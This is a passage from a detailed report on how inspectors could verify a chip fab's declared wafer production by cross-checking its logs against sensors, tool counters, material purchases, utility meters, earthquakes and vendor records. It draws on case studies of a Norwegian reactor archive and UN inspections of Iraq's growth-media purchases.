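1,500 ÷ (0.167 × 4,186) ≈ 2.15°C

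If an operator sets the RF power readings to zero but leaves the cooling-water temperatures unchanged, the water appears to warm up for no reason. To hide this, the operator must also lower the temperature readings, with the right delay after each change in power. Real tools also lose heat other than through the water, so the inspector should learn the normal relationship between power and water temperature from undisputed runs on the same tool instead of calculating it from a formula.

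This check is strongest if different people keep the two sets of readings. Lam Research's etch and deposition tools have more than 2,000 sensors, according to Semiconductor Engineering, but a single database may hold all their readings. Software that has learned how those readings vary together could then generate consistent false ones for every sensor. The RF data would be harder to falsify if an outside contractor ran the cooling plant and kept its own temperature records.

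### Fifty years of records at a Norwegian reactor

*Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology* (Reistad, Glaser and colleagues, 2022) compared sensors in this way using genuine old records from a Norwegian research reactor. The standard techniques for estimating a country's past production of material for nuclear weapons analyse physical samples from old facilities, and the team wanted to find out what operating records could add. North Korea set a precedent in 2008 when it handed over 18,000 pages of records to support its declaration of how much plutonium it had made, but little is publicly known about what came of them.

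The test case was JEEP II, a 2-megawatt civilian reactor at the Institute for Energy Technology in Kjeller, which ran for about 50 years until December 2018. In July 2021, the researchers reviewed its archive with help from a staff member who had long experience operating it. They write that they would have struggled to understand some entries without this person.

The archive held several records of the same events. Operators kept handwritten logbooks throughout the reactor's life, noting every startup and shutdown and recording important readings at least once an hour. Pen recorders drew sensor readings on paper rolls, using about 700 metres of paper in a typical year. From the early 2000s, digital recorders gradually replaced the pen recorders, saving a reading every 20 seconds, or 30,240 per channel each week.

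Only about 75 of the paper rolls were left, from 2008 to 2013. They had been kept despite a label on their shelf that read, in Norwegian, "discard after 5 years". Reistad and colleagues infer that staff had considered the rolls the least useful part of the archive, since the logbooks recorded the same data.

The researchers picked a week in early 2010 for which the temperatures were on paper and the radiation readings were in a digital file. The radiation readings came from ionisation chambers around the reactor tank, which produce an electric current that rises with the rate of fission. The temperatures were those of the cooling water, which left the core 6.15°C warmer than it entered at full power and normal flow. A shutdown should therefore appear in both records, as a drop in the current and in the temperature difference.

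On Saturday 6 February, the records showed six shutdowns. Reistad and colleagues calculated the reactor's capacity factor, which is the energy it produced as a share of what it would have produced at constant full power. It was 67.1 percent for that day and 66.9 percent for the week from 31 January to 6 February. The weekly figure is equivalent to 4.68 days at full power, or 9.36 megawatt-days. The daily figure implies about 7.9 hours of lost operation, or 79 minutes per shutdown, which is consistent with the 40 to 180 minutes these routine shutdowns typically lasted.

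One percentage covers a day and the other covers the week that includes it, so their closeness is not evidence that the sensors agreed. The study shows the two kinds of readings together for 6 February but does not calculate a separate capacity factor from each. The match between the records is therefore only visual, and the study does not measure how large a falsification the comparison would catch.

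The team also published a hash of the week's digital file, which would reveal any change made since July 2021 but not changes made in the 11 years before that.

Reistad and colleagues conclude that the records contain meaningful information that would be hard to fake, though they did not try to fake any. If reasonable doubts about authenticity persisted in a real dispute, they expect the documents would probably not play a major part and inspectors might return to physical samples. They also wonder why a state would hand over fabricated records when it could claim the real ones were lost or destroyed.

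A fab inspector could line up data in the same way from two sensors that respond to one event through different physics. The paper rolls are also a good reason to ask for data that the fab's engineers consider worthless. The help the researchers needed suggests that an inspector should interview former tool technicians early. Unlike JEEP II's staff, however, a fab's technicians might have reason to obstruct the work.

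The reactor was also easier to check in other ways. Its power level is a good guide to how much plutonium it could have made, whereas a fab tool's sensor readings may look the same for an AI chip, a phone chip and a test wafer. JEEP II's spent fuel is still on the site, where inspectors could in principle measure it, but a fab sells its wafers. Forensic examiners can also test old logbooks by analysing the ink or looking for impressions left by writing on the sheets above. These tests don't work on a fab's digital records, so the inspector depends more on copies and on who kept them.

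### If the operator has changed the counters

An operator that expects this comparison may alter the counters before the inspectors arrive. To detect this, inspectors can start by comparing the counters on one tool with each other. Suppose a tool makes 12 robot moves per wafer, and the operator lowers the wafer count by about 5 percent to match the altered log. Unless the operator also lowers the robot count to match, the tool will appear to make about 12.6 moves per wafer. Inspectors can compare this ratio with the tool's ratio before the hidden production began, which should have been steady, or with the ratio on other tools of the same model. A different recipe or a new robot program can also change the ratio, so inspectors need to know when these changed.

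A complete copy of the controller's disk, called an image, can reveal more than the number on the screen, such as old event logs, earlier counter values or modified counting software. The toolmaker can compare the software with the version it released. Fabs also have a reason to keep backup images, because they need to restore tools after disk failures. If the illustrative fab has one image from January 2023 and another from January 2024, the difference between their lifetime totals gives the year's passes without relying on the present reading. The operator could have altered the old images too, but only if it remembered that they contain counters.

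Worn parts provide a rough physical check. The lasers in many lithography tools fire between 1,000 and 6,000 pulses a second, according to the 2010 annual report (*Form 10-K*) of Cymer, a light-source maker. If each pass takes 10 seconds of firing at the highest rate, it uses 60,000 pulses. Cymer later announced that Toshiba Memory had successfully tested a service interval of 40 billion pulses. At that interval, the illustrative fab's declared production and its 3 percent allowance would require about 26 services a year across all the tools, and the hidden passes would raise this to about 27.

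One extra service a year would be easy to miss or explain. The service interval has also changed. Cymer said its new design extended it by 33 percent, which implies that the old interval was about 30 billion pulses. An inspector who applied the new interval to the old parts would overestimate the pulses by a third, far more than the gap in question. Some layers also need more pulses than others, so even an exact pulse count would not give an exact number of passes.

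If the worn parts still exist, examining them might be more precise than counting services. Cymer's report describes selling new core modules at a lower price to customers who returned the old ones, because the company could reuse some of the material. Once a part was returned, the fab's operator could no longer tamper with it, but Cymer may have dismantled it years before an inspector asked for it.

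A vendor's copy of the pulse count is likely to outlast the part. ASML (2025), the lithography company that now owns Cymer, states in its annual report that it bills OnPulse maintenance customers monthly, based on the pulses counted from each light source. If a fab has this service, ASML's accounts contain a dated figure for each month's use, and later edits to the tool's counter would not change that figure.

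## Comparing the log with purchases, stocks and waste of materials

An operator that has altered the execution log and the tool counters still has to account for the materials its wafers used up. To compare these with the log, an inspector first calculates a material balance:

material used = opening stock + purchases − closing stock − returns and discards

The log gives a second figure for the same quantity:

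expected use = logged wafer passes × use per pass

Suppose the illustrative fab began the year with 2,000 litres of photoresist, bought 36,500 litres, returned or threw away 820 litres, and ended the year with 2,400 litres. It therefore used 35,280 litres. If each logged pass takes 2 millilitres on average, including a normal share for rework and tests, the 16.8 million passes in the log should have used 33,600 litres. The fab used 1,680 litres more than that, which is the amount the 840,000 hidden passes used.

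A real inspector would not know so exactly how much resist each pass uses, because different layers need different resists and staff also flush resist through the pipes. If the inspector can predict a year's use to within 4 percent (one standard deviation), that is 1,344 litres, and the surplus is only 1.25 times as large. About 11 percent of honest fabs would show a surplus at least that large by chance. The resist comparison alone is therefore too weak to support an accusation, although it can add to evidence from other sources.

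Extending the balance over several years reduces some errors but not others. Miscounting the stock by two weeks' use causes an error of about 4 percent over one year but less than 1 percent over five. But if the inspector's figure for the use per pass is 4 percent too low, an honest fab will show a false surplus of about 4 percent however long the period.

### Which materials are the best evidence

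Blank wafers are the best material for counting production, because each wafer start takes exactly one, so the inspector doesn't need to estimate use per pass. The main difficulty is that test wafers are also blanks. Suppose the illustrative fab buys 300,000 blanks, of which 252,000 become products and 48,000 are used for tests. The operator can claim that it used 60,000 for tests, and the purchases will then match the altered log, which shows only 240,000 product wafers. Reclaimed wafers make the count harder still, because they may appear in the delivery records twice.

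The supplier's invoices may help to separate product wafers from test wafers, because wafers for advanced chips usually have to meet tighter specifications and many have an extra layer of silicon grown on the surface. If these details let the inspector estimate the number of product wafers with a standard deviation of 1 percent of the declared total, or 2,400 wafers, the 12,000 hidden wafers would amount to 5 standard deviations.

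Suppliers also laser-mark many wafers with an identification code. If the supplier kept a list of the codes and the fab logged them, the inspector can search for wafers that arrived but never entered the log, which could expose even a single hidden lot.

Photoresist is the next most useful material to compare with the log, since the amount used depends on the number of lithography passes. The resists for the most advanced layers also come from only a few companies, most of them Japanese. Polishing slurry and pads are less precise because staff flush slurry lines between runs and can change a pad early. Special gases are even less precise because tools use some of them to clean empty chambers, and cylinders go back to the supplier with some gas left inside.

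Photomask orders identify the product but not the quantity, because the same set of masks can print 1,000 wafers or 12,000. Some large chipmakers also make their own masks, so there is no outside mask maker to ask.

| Material | What it measures | Main source of error | Outsiders who may have records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers | Wafer starts | Test and reclaimed wafers | Wafer maker, reclaim firm, shipper, customs |
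| Photoresist | Lithography passes | Volume per pass; expired bottles | Resist maker, shipper, customs, waste contractor |
| Polishing slurry and pads | Polishing passes | Flushing; early pad changes | Supplier, shipper, customs, waste contractor |
| Special gases | Deposition and etching, roughly | Chamber cleaning; gas left in cylinders | Gas company, shipper, customs |
| Photomasks | Which product the fab printed | No link to the number of wafers | Mask maker, if it is a separate company |

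The tax office may have invoices for all of these purchases, but an invoice filed for tax may give a price without a quantity. Customs categories are often too broad to distinguish an advanced resist from other photographic chemicals. The supplier's delivery records are therefore the most valuable, and the tax and customs records are mainly useful for checking whether the supplier is telling the truth. Spare parts are purchases too, but the toolmakers' service records are more informative about them.

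Waste records are most useful for checking an operator's explanation for a discrepancy. If the operator claims that the surplus 1,680 litres of resist expired unused, the waste contractor should have collected 420 full four-litre bottles. The weight of the waste is a poor measure of how much resist the fab used, because most of the resist that a tool applies spins off the wafer and drains away mixed with solvent.

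### Ways to make the balance come out right

An operator can buy materials before the period that the inspector will examine. If it buys 12,000 extra blank wafers in 2022 and uses them in 2024, its purchases for 2024 will match the altered log. The balance will still reveal the hidden wafers if the recorded opening stock is correct, so the operator also has to leave the stockpile out of the stock records.

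The inspector can start the balance earlier, ideally before the operator had a motive to lie. The 2022 purchases will then exceed the wafers used and in stock combined. An auditor's year-end stock count may also show the stockpile. Neither check is possible if the records from 2022 are gone. Resist is harder to stockpile than wafers because it usually expires within about a year.

An inspector who asks suppliers only about deliveries to the fab will miss materials that the fab bought through another company. The inspector should ask for deliveries to every customer in the region and check whether each one could have used what it bought. A trading company that has no fab but bought 12,000 advanced wafers should be able to say who received them. A sister fab that bought the same wafers could have used them legitimately, so the inspector would need its log as well.

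Exaggerating the use per pass requires no secret purchases. If the operator of the illustrative fab claims that a pass takes 2.1 millilitres of resist instead of 2, the expected use rises to 35,280 litres and the surplus disappears. The inspector can check the claim against the pump settings in the coating recipes, the tool's trace data and the resist maker's recommendations. Exaggerating resist use also doesn't explain extra blank wafers or slurry, so the operator needs a separate explanation for each material.

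### The missing growth media in Iraq

In the 1990s, United Nations inspectors used a material balance to test Iraq's false account of its past biological weapons production. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its biological weapons, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check compliance. Iraq said it had never had such weapons, only a research programme with ten staff that had produced ten papers.

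The material was growth medium, a mixture of nutrients in which bacteria multiply. Hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections, while a weapons plant needs tonnes. According to FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, in autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it had learned from inspections and friendly governments, and tried to draw up a balance of the media and equipment Iraq had acquired.

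The purchase figures came partly from abroad. UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM, reported in *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005) that inspectors found media in Iraq in its original packaging and used this to identify a foreign supplier. The supplier then told them which types it had sold to Iraq and how much of each.

According to a United Nations report of April 1995, an Iraqi import agency had bought nearly 39 tonnes of media in 1988. Inspectors could account for about 22 tonnes, which were still in storage in Iraq, so about 17 tonnes were missing.

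Iraq said the agency had bought the media for hospitals and had ordered too much by mistake. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so 39 tonnes would have lasted them about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years.

The packaging was also inconsistent with hospital use. Media spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals normally receive it in packages of 1 kilogram or less, but this order came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The order also left out the types that hospitals used most. The Ministry of Health, meanwhile, kept buying its usual small packages. It bought kilogram quantities of two types of media only months after the import agency had bought 2¼ tonnes of the same types.

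Iraq said that it had sent the missing 17 tonnes of media to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed them after the war along with all the paperwork. It claimed to have sent none to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq still had tonnes of the same media in good condition, but it had not tried to resupply the hospitals. It produced documents to show that a Ministry of Health store had received the media, but later admitted that it had "recreated" these documents.

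UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its conclusions in February 1995, and Iraq denied everything. By June, a further United Nations report had cited new documents from supporting governments, but Iraq was refusing to discuss the subject. On 1 July, it admitted running an offensive programme and producing biological agents, but still denied putting them into weapons. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) describes how Iraq withdrew that denial on 17 August and declared that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

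The material balance was only part of the reason Iraq made its disclosures in 1995. UNMOVIC writes that inspectors used the supplier's information to press Iraq for them. But Iraq also wanted the Security Council to lift sanctions, and said so when it agreed to address the biological programme. The August admission came ten days after Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, left Baghdad for Jordan. Inspectors could tell from the missing media that the hospital story was false, but not how many bombs Iraq had filled.

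Iraq later explained that a state drug company had provided cover for the growth media its weapons programme consumed, according to UNSCOM's account, published with the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). Officials drew up papers showing deliveries to regions where there had been riots, so that nobody could trace them.

### Why the published tonnages differ

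Later accounts give larger totals than the 39 tonnes in the April 1995 report, which covers one agency's imports in 1988. According to UNSCOM's 1999 account, Iraq acknowledged importing over 40 tonnes in 1988 and had failed to declare at least another 600 kilograms. UNMOVIC (2003) puts total imports at about 43 tonnes, with large purchases continuing until early 1990. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which summarises a paper by former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, reports that 42 tonnes were imported before 1991, of which 22 were found and 20 were missing.

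The reports do not reconcile these totals, but much of the difference is probably because they cover different years and because inspectors discovered some orders later. Every total leaves a gap of at least 17 tonnes. A fab inspector comparing invoices from several suppliers should expect similar disagreements and record which dates and buyers each total includes.

### Losses that exactly fill the gap

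After admitting the programme, Iraq had to explain where all the media had gone, and its new figures balanced suspiciously well. For peptone, an ingredient it used to grow the bacterium that causes gas gangrene, Iraq declared that it had bought 1,500 kilograms, used 45 and had 750 left in 1991. It declared the rest as lost or wasted:

1,500 − 45 − 750 = 705 kilograms

Iraq said thieves had taken most of this from a school where it had stored media during the war. It had not investigated the theft and said nobody could recall the amounts. UNSCOM had reason to believe the theft never happened, and wrote that the loss looked like "a calculation designed to bring the material balance to zero".

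A fab operator could calculate its figures for scrap, expired resist or test wafers by subtracting logged use from purchases. The records would then always balance, so the balance would not be evidence of honesty. The inspector should ask how staff measured each loss at the time, and treat any figure not based on such a measurement as unexplained.

Even a sound material balance can miss a small diversion. In 2003, UNMOVIC found that the overall figures for growth media agreed to within a few percent of the total. But the uncertainty for yeast extract was at least 140 kilograms, which would have been enough to make 7,000 litres of anthrax. UNMOVIC decided that further investigation was unlikely to make the figure more precise.

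The balance also helped rule out production that the equipment could have handled. From the capacity of Iraq's fermenters alone, the tanks in which it grew bacteria, UNMOVIC estimated that Iraq could have made another 7,000 litres of botulinum toxin. It then concluded that too little of the necessary growth media was missing for Iraq to have made that much. Similarly, the illustrative fab's lithography tools have time for millions of extra passes, but the fab can't have used all that time for products if it never obtained enough blank wafers.

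### What a fab with domestic suppliers would change

The inspectors in Iraq benefited from having evidence spread across many countries. UNMOVIC counted more than 200 foreign suppliers of major items for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, along with about 80 branches of foreign banks and dozens of shipping companies. Iraq had stockpiled some items in case export controls tightened. It had also tried to hide its purchases behind front companies, brokers, cash payments and false certificates naming other users. These methods made the trail longer, but each extra bank or shipper could also have a record of the deal. Some suppliers and governments still refused to disclose what they had sold.

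It also helped the inspectors that Iraq did not know what its suppliers had revealed. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996) describes how Iraq tried to work out what the inspectors knew and then admitted only that much. But Iraq did not always guess correctly, and UNMOVIC reports that in many cases it named suppliers the inspectors had not heard of. A fab inspector should therefore obtain the operator's declaration before revealing any supplier's figures.

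Dates in purchasing records can be as revealing as quantities. Iraq said it approved the site of its main biological weapons plant, known as Project 324, on 24 March 1988. UNMOVIC's *Compendium* notes that an import agency's logbook contains three purchases for Project 324 in 1987, which suggests the project began earlier. The date of a photomask order could similarly contradict a fab's claim about when it started making a chip.

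A state that is hiding a fab's activity can order a domestic supplier to change its records. The inspector could try to trace the supplier's own imports of raw materials, but a supplier that serves many fabs could explain a 5 percent difference at one of them in other ways. Iraq had researched making its own growth media, which would have left no foreign supplier's sales records to check. China has been developing its own makers of wafers and chemicals, so foreign records may be more complete for a Chinese fab's earlier years than for its recent ones.

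A fab can hide the extra wafers even if only part of its supply is domestic. Suppose foreign companies supply 80 percent of the illustrative fab's declared product wafers, or 192,000, and a domestic company supplies the other 48,000. If all 12,000 hidden wafers come from the domestic company, the foreign records will match the declaration exactly. But the domestic company will have to conceal deliveries equal to 25 percent of those it declares. The inspector should therefore examine that company's output and raw materials, even when the records for the other 80 percent match.

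A larger gap can be detected with a less precise estimate of use. About 44 percent of the media in the April 1995 report was missing, so even an error of several percent would not have changed the conclusion. To detect a 5 percent surplus at 3 standard deviations, an inspector must predict the fab's use to within about 1.7 percent. That may be possible for blank wafers if the invoices separate product wafers from test wafers, but it is unlikely for resist.

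A fab's purchases are also easier to explain innocently than tonnes of growth media in large drums, which made no sense for hospitals. Phone chips need the same blank wafers and much the same chemicals as AI chips.

The inspector can still look for purchases that do not fit their stated purpose, like the drums Iraq said were for its hospitals. If the operator says that 12,000 extra wafers were for testing, the invoices should list test-grade wafers. If they list expensive product-grade wafers instead, and the fab kept buying cheap test wafers at its usual rate, the purchases do not fit the explanation.

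## Comparing the log with utility data and dated outside events

Electricity and water bills are poor evidence of how many wafers a fab made, though detailed meter readings are better evidence of when its tools were running. An inspector can also check the log's dates against earthquakes and power failures, whose timing the operator does not control.

### Why the bill hardly changes

A fab has to keep its cleanroom at a steady temperature, humidity and pressure around the clock. *Simulation for an Energy-Efficient Semiconductor Manufacturing Network* (Ehm, Ismail and colleagues, 2024) describes a fab where this kind of infrastructure used 66 percent of the energy and production equipment used 34 percent. Other sources report a larger share for the equipment. EPRI's *Worldwide Fab Energy Survey Report* (1999), which covers 14 fabs, puts it at over 40 percent, with another 25 percent for chillers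 and 11 percent for recirculating air. *Power consumption of semiconductor fabs in Taiwan* (Hu and Chuah, 2003) reports that facility systems used about 57 percent at nine fabs, which leaves about 43 percent for the equipment. Interface's more recent *Semiconductor Emission Explorer* puts the equipment's share at 56 percent.

Much of the tools' share is constant too. Fabs usually leave idle tools on standby because a tool that has been off can take up to a week to return to its earlier conditions, according to Ehm and colleagues. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Strategies for energy reduction in semiconductor manufacturing* (2008), heating and vacuum pumps take 70 to 90 percent of a tool's power. In measurements from 2000, some tools drew nearly as much power when idle as when processing wafers.

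An old rule of thumb, which Ehm and colleagues cite, is that 30 percent of a fab's energy use varies with production. If this is true of the illustrative fab, the 5 percent of extra wafers add:

0.30 × 5 percent = 1.5 percent

Suppose the fab's yearly electricity use also varies by 3 percent (one standard deviation) for reasons the inspector cannot account for, such as weather or new equipment. The extra electricity used for the hidden wafers is then half a standard deviation, and about 31 percent of honest fabs would show a surplus at least that large.

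The 30 percent may be too high. If the tools use 45 percent of the power and four-fifths of that goes to heaters and pumps that never slow down, only 9 percent varies with production, and the hidden wafers add 0.45 percent to the bill. Even if the tools use 56 percent and all of it varies, the wafers add only 2.8 percent, which is still less than one standard deviation.

Direct measurements would narrow this range, but Hopf, Ismail and colleagues (2022) write in *Energy-Efficient Semiconductor Manufacturing* that few machines have energy sensors. Companies often have figures only for whole buildings, which cannot show how production volume affects consumption. Hopf and colleagues therefore estimated the shares with a simulation and assumed that the variable part rises linearly with output.

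The inspector also needs an estimate of how much energy the fab should have used, and other fabs are a poor guide. *Analysis of Energy Consumption in Fabs* (Pillai, 2011) pooled industry surveys from 1997, 2007 and 2011. After adjustment for wafer area and the number of mask layers, the least efficient fab used more than five times as much energy as the most efficient.

The fab's own past is a better guide, but its efficiency also changes. Chen, in *Energy Efficiency Standards Initiative*, states that energy use per unit of wafer area rises by 5 to 10 percent a year worldwide. Pillai found it roughly constant between 1997 and 2011, so the trend may depend on the period and the kind of chip. A 5 percent rise would be more than three times the effect of the hidden wafers. An operator could therefore attribute the surplus to a more complicated process, and that explanation might be true.

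Water data have a similar problem, because fabs recycle water. Suppose the example fab recycles 80 percent of its water and buys the rest. If it raises the recycled share to 81 percent, its purchases fall by 5 percent. That offsets the extra water needed for the hidden wafers almost exactly, even if all the fab's water use rises with production. A city's meter may also miss some of the supply. UMC's *ESG Performance*, a page of environmental figures from a Taiwanese chipmaker, lists reclaimed water as well as municipal water, and groundwater at a Japanese subsidiary.

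### When a meter can expose hidden work

Electricity data is much stronger evidence if the log shows a whole production line shut down. The hidden wafers in the illustrative fab need about 17 days of lithography at its normal rate. Suppose the operator did this work in a single block and logged it as a maintenance shutdown. If the fab normally draws 100 megawatts, a real shutdown with the tools on standby would cut that to about 70. Meter readings that stayed near 100 megawatts for 17 days would contradict the log, even though the extra energy is only about 1.4 percent of the year's total.

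The inspector can compare the site's load in each hour with the number of passes in the log. If the hidden lots ran mostly at night, the site will have used more electricity per logged pass at night than during the day. Hourly readings are less useful if the lots ran evenly over the year, because they would add about 1.5 megawatts to the load in every hour, and a slightly inefficient chiller could add as much.

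Meters on individual tools avoid most of this background. *Exploit the Value of Production Data to Discover Opportunities for Saving Power* (Yu, Chien and Kuo, 2017) develops a way to estimate how much electricity particular sets of tools use for each wafer step. An inspector could use such estimates to learn a tool's normal consumption.

The difference in power draw between idle and busy tools is also growing. SEMI's *Being "Idle" to Make Money* (2018) explains that fabs used to have no good way to tell when they could power down a tool, and describes new standards for energy-saving modes. TSMC began introducing such a mode on its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines in September 2025. The mode cuts a machine's power draw by 44 percent, and the fab's automation system controls it based on production needs.

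Suppose the illustrative fab's 15 lithography tools cut their power by 44 percent when idle. The hidden passes keep each tool at full power for an extra 46 minutes a day. This raises its annual electricity use by only about 1.7 percent, but minute-by-minute readings for each tool would show full power at times when the log shows it idle. Records from before the fab adopted the saving mode would show a smaller difference, or none. The fab could alter those readings, though, and the utility's own meter usually sits at the edge of the site and records only the total.

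### Earthquakes as time checks

At 12:17 a.m. on 21 January 2025, a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck southern Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* reports that TSMC evacuated staff from its central and southern sites and halted production. The figure in the title is an upper estimate from another news site, ComputerBase. TSMC's *January 2025 Revenue Report and the Statement on the Impact of Earthquake* (2025) gives no number but confirms that the company had to scrap some unfinished wafers. TSMC's buildings had no structural damage, and its power and water supplies were working normally.

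An earthquake in April 2024 had similar effects. According to Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Estimates TWD 127.7 Billion Damage from Taiwan Earthquake... Price Increase Expected*, TSMC had no power outage but had to discard wafers that were in production. (The headline's figure is in Korean won, not TWD.) In either case, the utility might have recorded nothing unusual at the site, so the inspector would have to look for the earthquake in the fab's own records.

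A genuine log from an affected fab should show steps that began before 12:17 and did not finish normally, then a period with few or no new steps. Staff would then have put lots on hold, recalibrated tools, run test wafers and scrapped damaged product. The tools' alarms and trace data should show the same interruption.

An operator who invents log entries without allowing for an earthquake will record work during hours when the tools were stopped. If the operator of the illustrative fab added 480 false test lots to explain the surplus on its tool counters, the log would have to include almost four false lithography visits an hour. If an earthquake stopped the tools for six hours, about 23 of those visits would fall within the stoppage.

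Checking the log against the January 2025 earthquake can detect lots with altered dates. If the operator moves a lot's history back by six months, the log will show the lot stopping for no reason in July 2024 and missing from the fab in January 2025, when its wafers were actually in a stopped tool. Old scrap reports or hold notices may still list it there. The check does not detect deleted lots, because the remaining lots still show the earthquake correctly.

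The shaking also varied by location. Tom's Hardware reported level 5 shaking at the Southern Taiwan Science Park, level 4 at the Central Taiwan Science Park, and milder tremors in Hsinchu. If an operator attributed a southern fab's lots to a fab in Hsinchu, those lots might show a long stoppage that the Hsinchu fab's other lots do not.

Investigators can also use an earthquake to check the fab's clocks, because outside seismometers record when the ground shook. If the seismometers recorded shaking at 12:17 but every tool's alarms begin at 12:21, the fab's clock was probably four minutes fast, and other events from that week should show about the same error.

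Insurance files may contain an outside count of the damage. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* gives its earthquake losses, after insurance, as about NT$3 billion for the second quarter of 2024 and NT$5.3 billion for the first quarter of 2025. Suppose an earthquake ruins 2,000 of the 63,000 unfinished wafers in the illustrative fab, including about 95 from hidden lots. If the operator claimed for all 2,000 and later deleted the hidden lots from the log, the insurer's list would have about 95 more ruined wafers than the log. An operator already hiding the lots at the time would probably leave them out of the claim.

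### Power failures and voltage dips

A forger is unlikely to forget a major earthquake, and can see from the genuine lots in the log when work stopped. The effects of smaller disturbances are harder to fake. A voltage dip may last only a fraction of a second, but it can stop some tools while others keep running. To invent a convincing lot, the forger has to know how the particular tool responded and make its alarms, trace data and repair entries agree.

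News reports and grid companies can supply the times to examine. For example, TrendForce's *Update on Shutdown of Hsinta Power Plant on May 13* (2021) records that a power plant in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, shut down unexpectedly at 2:37 p.m. A plant shutdown does not prove that any particular fab lost power, so the inspector should first look at undisputed lots. If nine tools on one electrical feed stopped at 2:37 and a disputed lot continued on a tenth, the operator should have to explain why, though the tenth tool may have had backup power.

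Utility data can also test an operator's excuses. If the operator blames a blackout for a missing day of records, the utility's readings should show the site's load falling that day. Water restrictions are less useful for dating individual entries, because they can last for weeks and a fab may keep running by recycling more water or trucking it in.

### Dating a power log by the grid's frequency

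Mains electricity alternates at about 50 or 60 cycles a second, depending on the country. The exact frequency drifts slightly as supply and demand change, and the drift is the same throughout a connected grid. Audio recordings often pick up a faint hum from nearby wiring. Forensic examiners can extract the hum's frequency and look for the same pattern in a dated reference record.

A simple way to measure the match is to slide the recording along the reference and calculate, at each position:

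mismatch = sum of (recorded frequency − reference frequency)²

Suppose a recording contains the frequencies 49.98, 50.01 and 50.02, and the reference for five successive seconds is 50.00, 49.98, 50.01, 50.02 and 49.99. The mismatch, measured as the sum of squared differences, is 0.0014 if the recording began in the first second, zero if it began in the second, and 0.0019 if it began in the third, so it probably began in the second. Real recordings need to be much longer, because short patterns recur by chance.

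Hua, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability of Power System Frequency on Times-Stamping Digital Recordings*, tested how long a recording must be to be dated by its mains frequency, using about three years of data from the Central China Grid as the reference. They cut random segments from the reference, added noise, and checked whether software could find each segment's original position to within 10 seconds. With noise about 300 times as powerful as the mains signal, one-minute segments matched correctly only half the time, even when the software searched only one hour of the reference. Segments of eight minutes or more matched every time in a reference 1,000 times as long. When the noise was 1,000 times as powerful as the signal, the method failed.

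The test somewhat favoured the method because the test segments came from the reference itself. Hua and colleagues deliberately left out problems such as faulty recording devices and inaccurate clocks.

An inspector might be able to date a fab's power-quality logs in the same way, though this is a proposal with no known published test. The logs could be easier to date than audio, because a monitor connected directly to the supply gets a strong signal and may run for months. The inspector would also have a claimed date to check, instead of years to search. But the monitor must have stored the frequency every few seconds, or the voltage in enough detail to calculate it. Ordinary trace data, at 10 readings a second, is too coarse for this, because following a 50-cycle-per-second wave takes more than 100 readings a second.

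A match between the frequency in the log and the utility's data would show when the monitor recorded the voltage, but not that the power readings are genuine. An operator could make a busy tool look idle by lowering the current readings without changing the voltage, and the frequency would still match. The method is more likely to catch an operator who replaces the whole log for a busy week with a copy from a quiet one, because the copied frequencies would belong to the wrong dates.

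The inspector also needs a reference that the operator did not supply. Hua and colleagues recorded theirs with a transformer and a computer plugged into an ordinary socket, which any organisation on the same grid could do. A foreign embassy, for example, could start recording now and publish a hash of the data each day. For the frequency in past years, the inspector depends on recordings that others happened to make at the time.

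### Who keeps the meter data

Utilities commonly meter large industrial customers every 15 to 60 minutes because they charge for peak demand as well as total use. They keep these readings for varying lengths of time, and monthly bills may be available for years longer. The inspector should therefore send the utility a preservation request early and ask whether it still has the interval readings, any records of disturbances and a list of the meters that served the site.

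The list matters because some fabs generate their own power. GlobalFoundries' *Fab 1 Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Disclosure* states that its Dresden fab gets most of its power from two gas-burning plants and only part of its electricity from the public grid. At a site like this, the inspector would also need the gas supplier's delivery records. Otherwise, an operator could process the hidden wafers with power from its own generators without raising the grid meter reading.

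Some utility data also appears in published statistics, but seldom in enough detail to check a single fab. The Taipei Times (2024) reports on a monthly index from the Taiwan Research Institute that tracks heavy electricity users, including chip firms. A forger could not alter these figures after publication, but they combine many companies, so an extra 1.5 percent at one fab would be too small to notice in the total.

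A state that owns the utility would only have to change the interval readings, because a 1.5 percent surplus on the annual bill proves nothing. Nuclear inspectors use tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared facilities, and Baker notes that these agencies have satellites. A satellite that measures heat might show that a supposedly closed fab was still running its cooling towers, but it could not detect a 5 percent increase in wafer production.

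Earthquake records are much harder for a state to control than records of voltage dips. Seismometers in other countries detect large earthquakes, and Baker notes that the system for detecting nuclear tests includes an international network of 300 sensor stations. A state can falsify its fab's log for the time of an earthquake, but it cannot remove the earthquake from other countries' records. The main record of a local voltage dip, however, may belong to the same state-owned utility that supplies the fab.

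## Comparing the log with equipment vendors' service records

A state has less power over a toolmaker in the Netherlands or California than over its own electricity company, which it can force to change a meter reading. Toolmakers often service the machines they sell, and an old service report can contain a counter reading that nobody at the fab can now change. But the inspector has to persuade the vendor to share the report, and foreign vendors no longer service every tool in China's fabs.

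### What vendors record

When a vendor installs a tool, it typically records the serial number, the site, the configuration and the date the customer accepted it. After later visits, the vendor writes reports that list the work done, the parts replaced and often the tool's counter readings. The table shows where these records are usually kept. It reflects common practice, because service contracts vary and are rarely public.

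| Record | Who usually has a copy | What it could contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Installation and acceptance | Vendor, fab | Production dated before the tool was ready |
| Field visits | Vendor, fab | An invented repair |
| Counter readings at service | Vendor, fab | A log or counter that somebody altered later |
| Parts shipped | Vendor, shipper, fab | A claim that a tool stood idle for months |
| Remote diagnostics | Vendor, if the fab allows the connection | False idle time |
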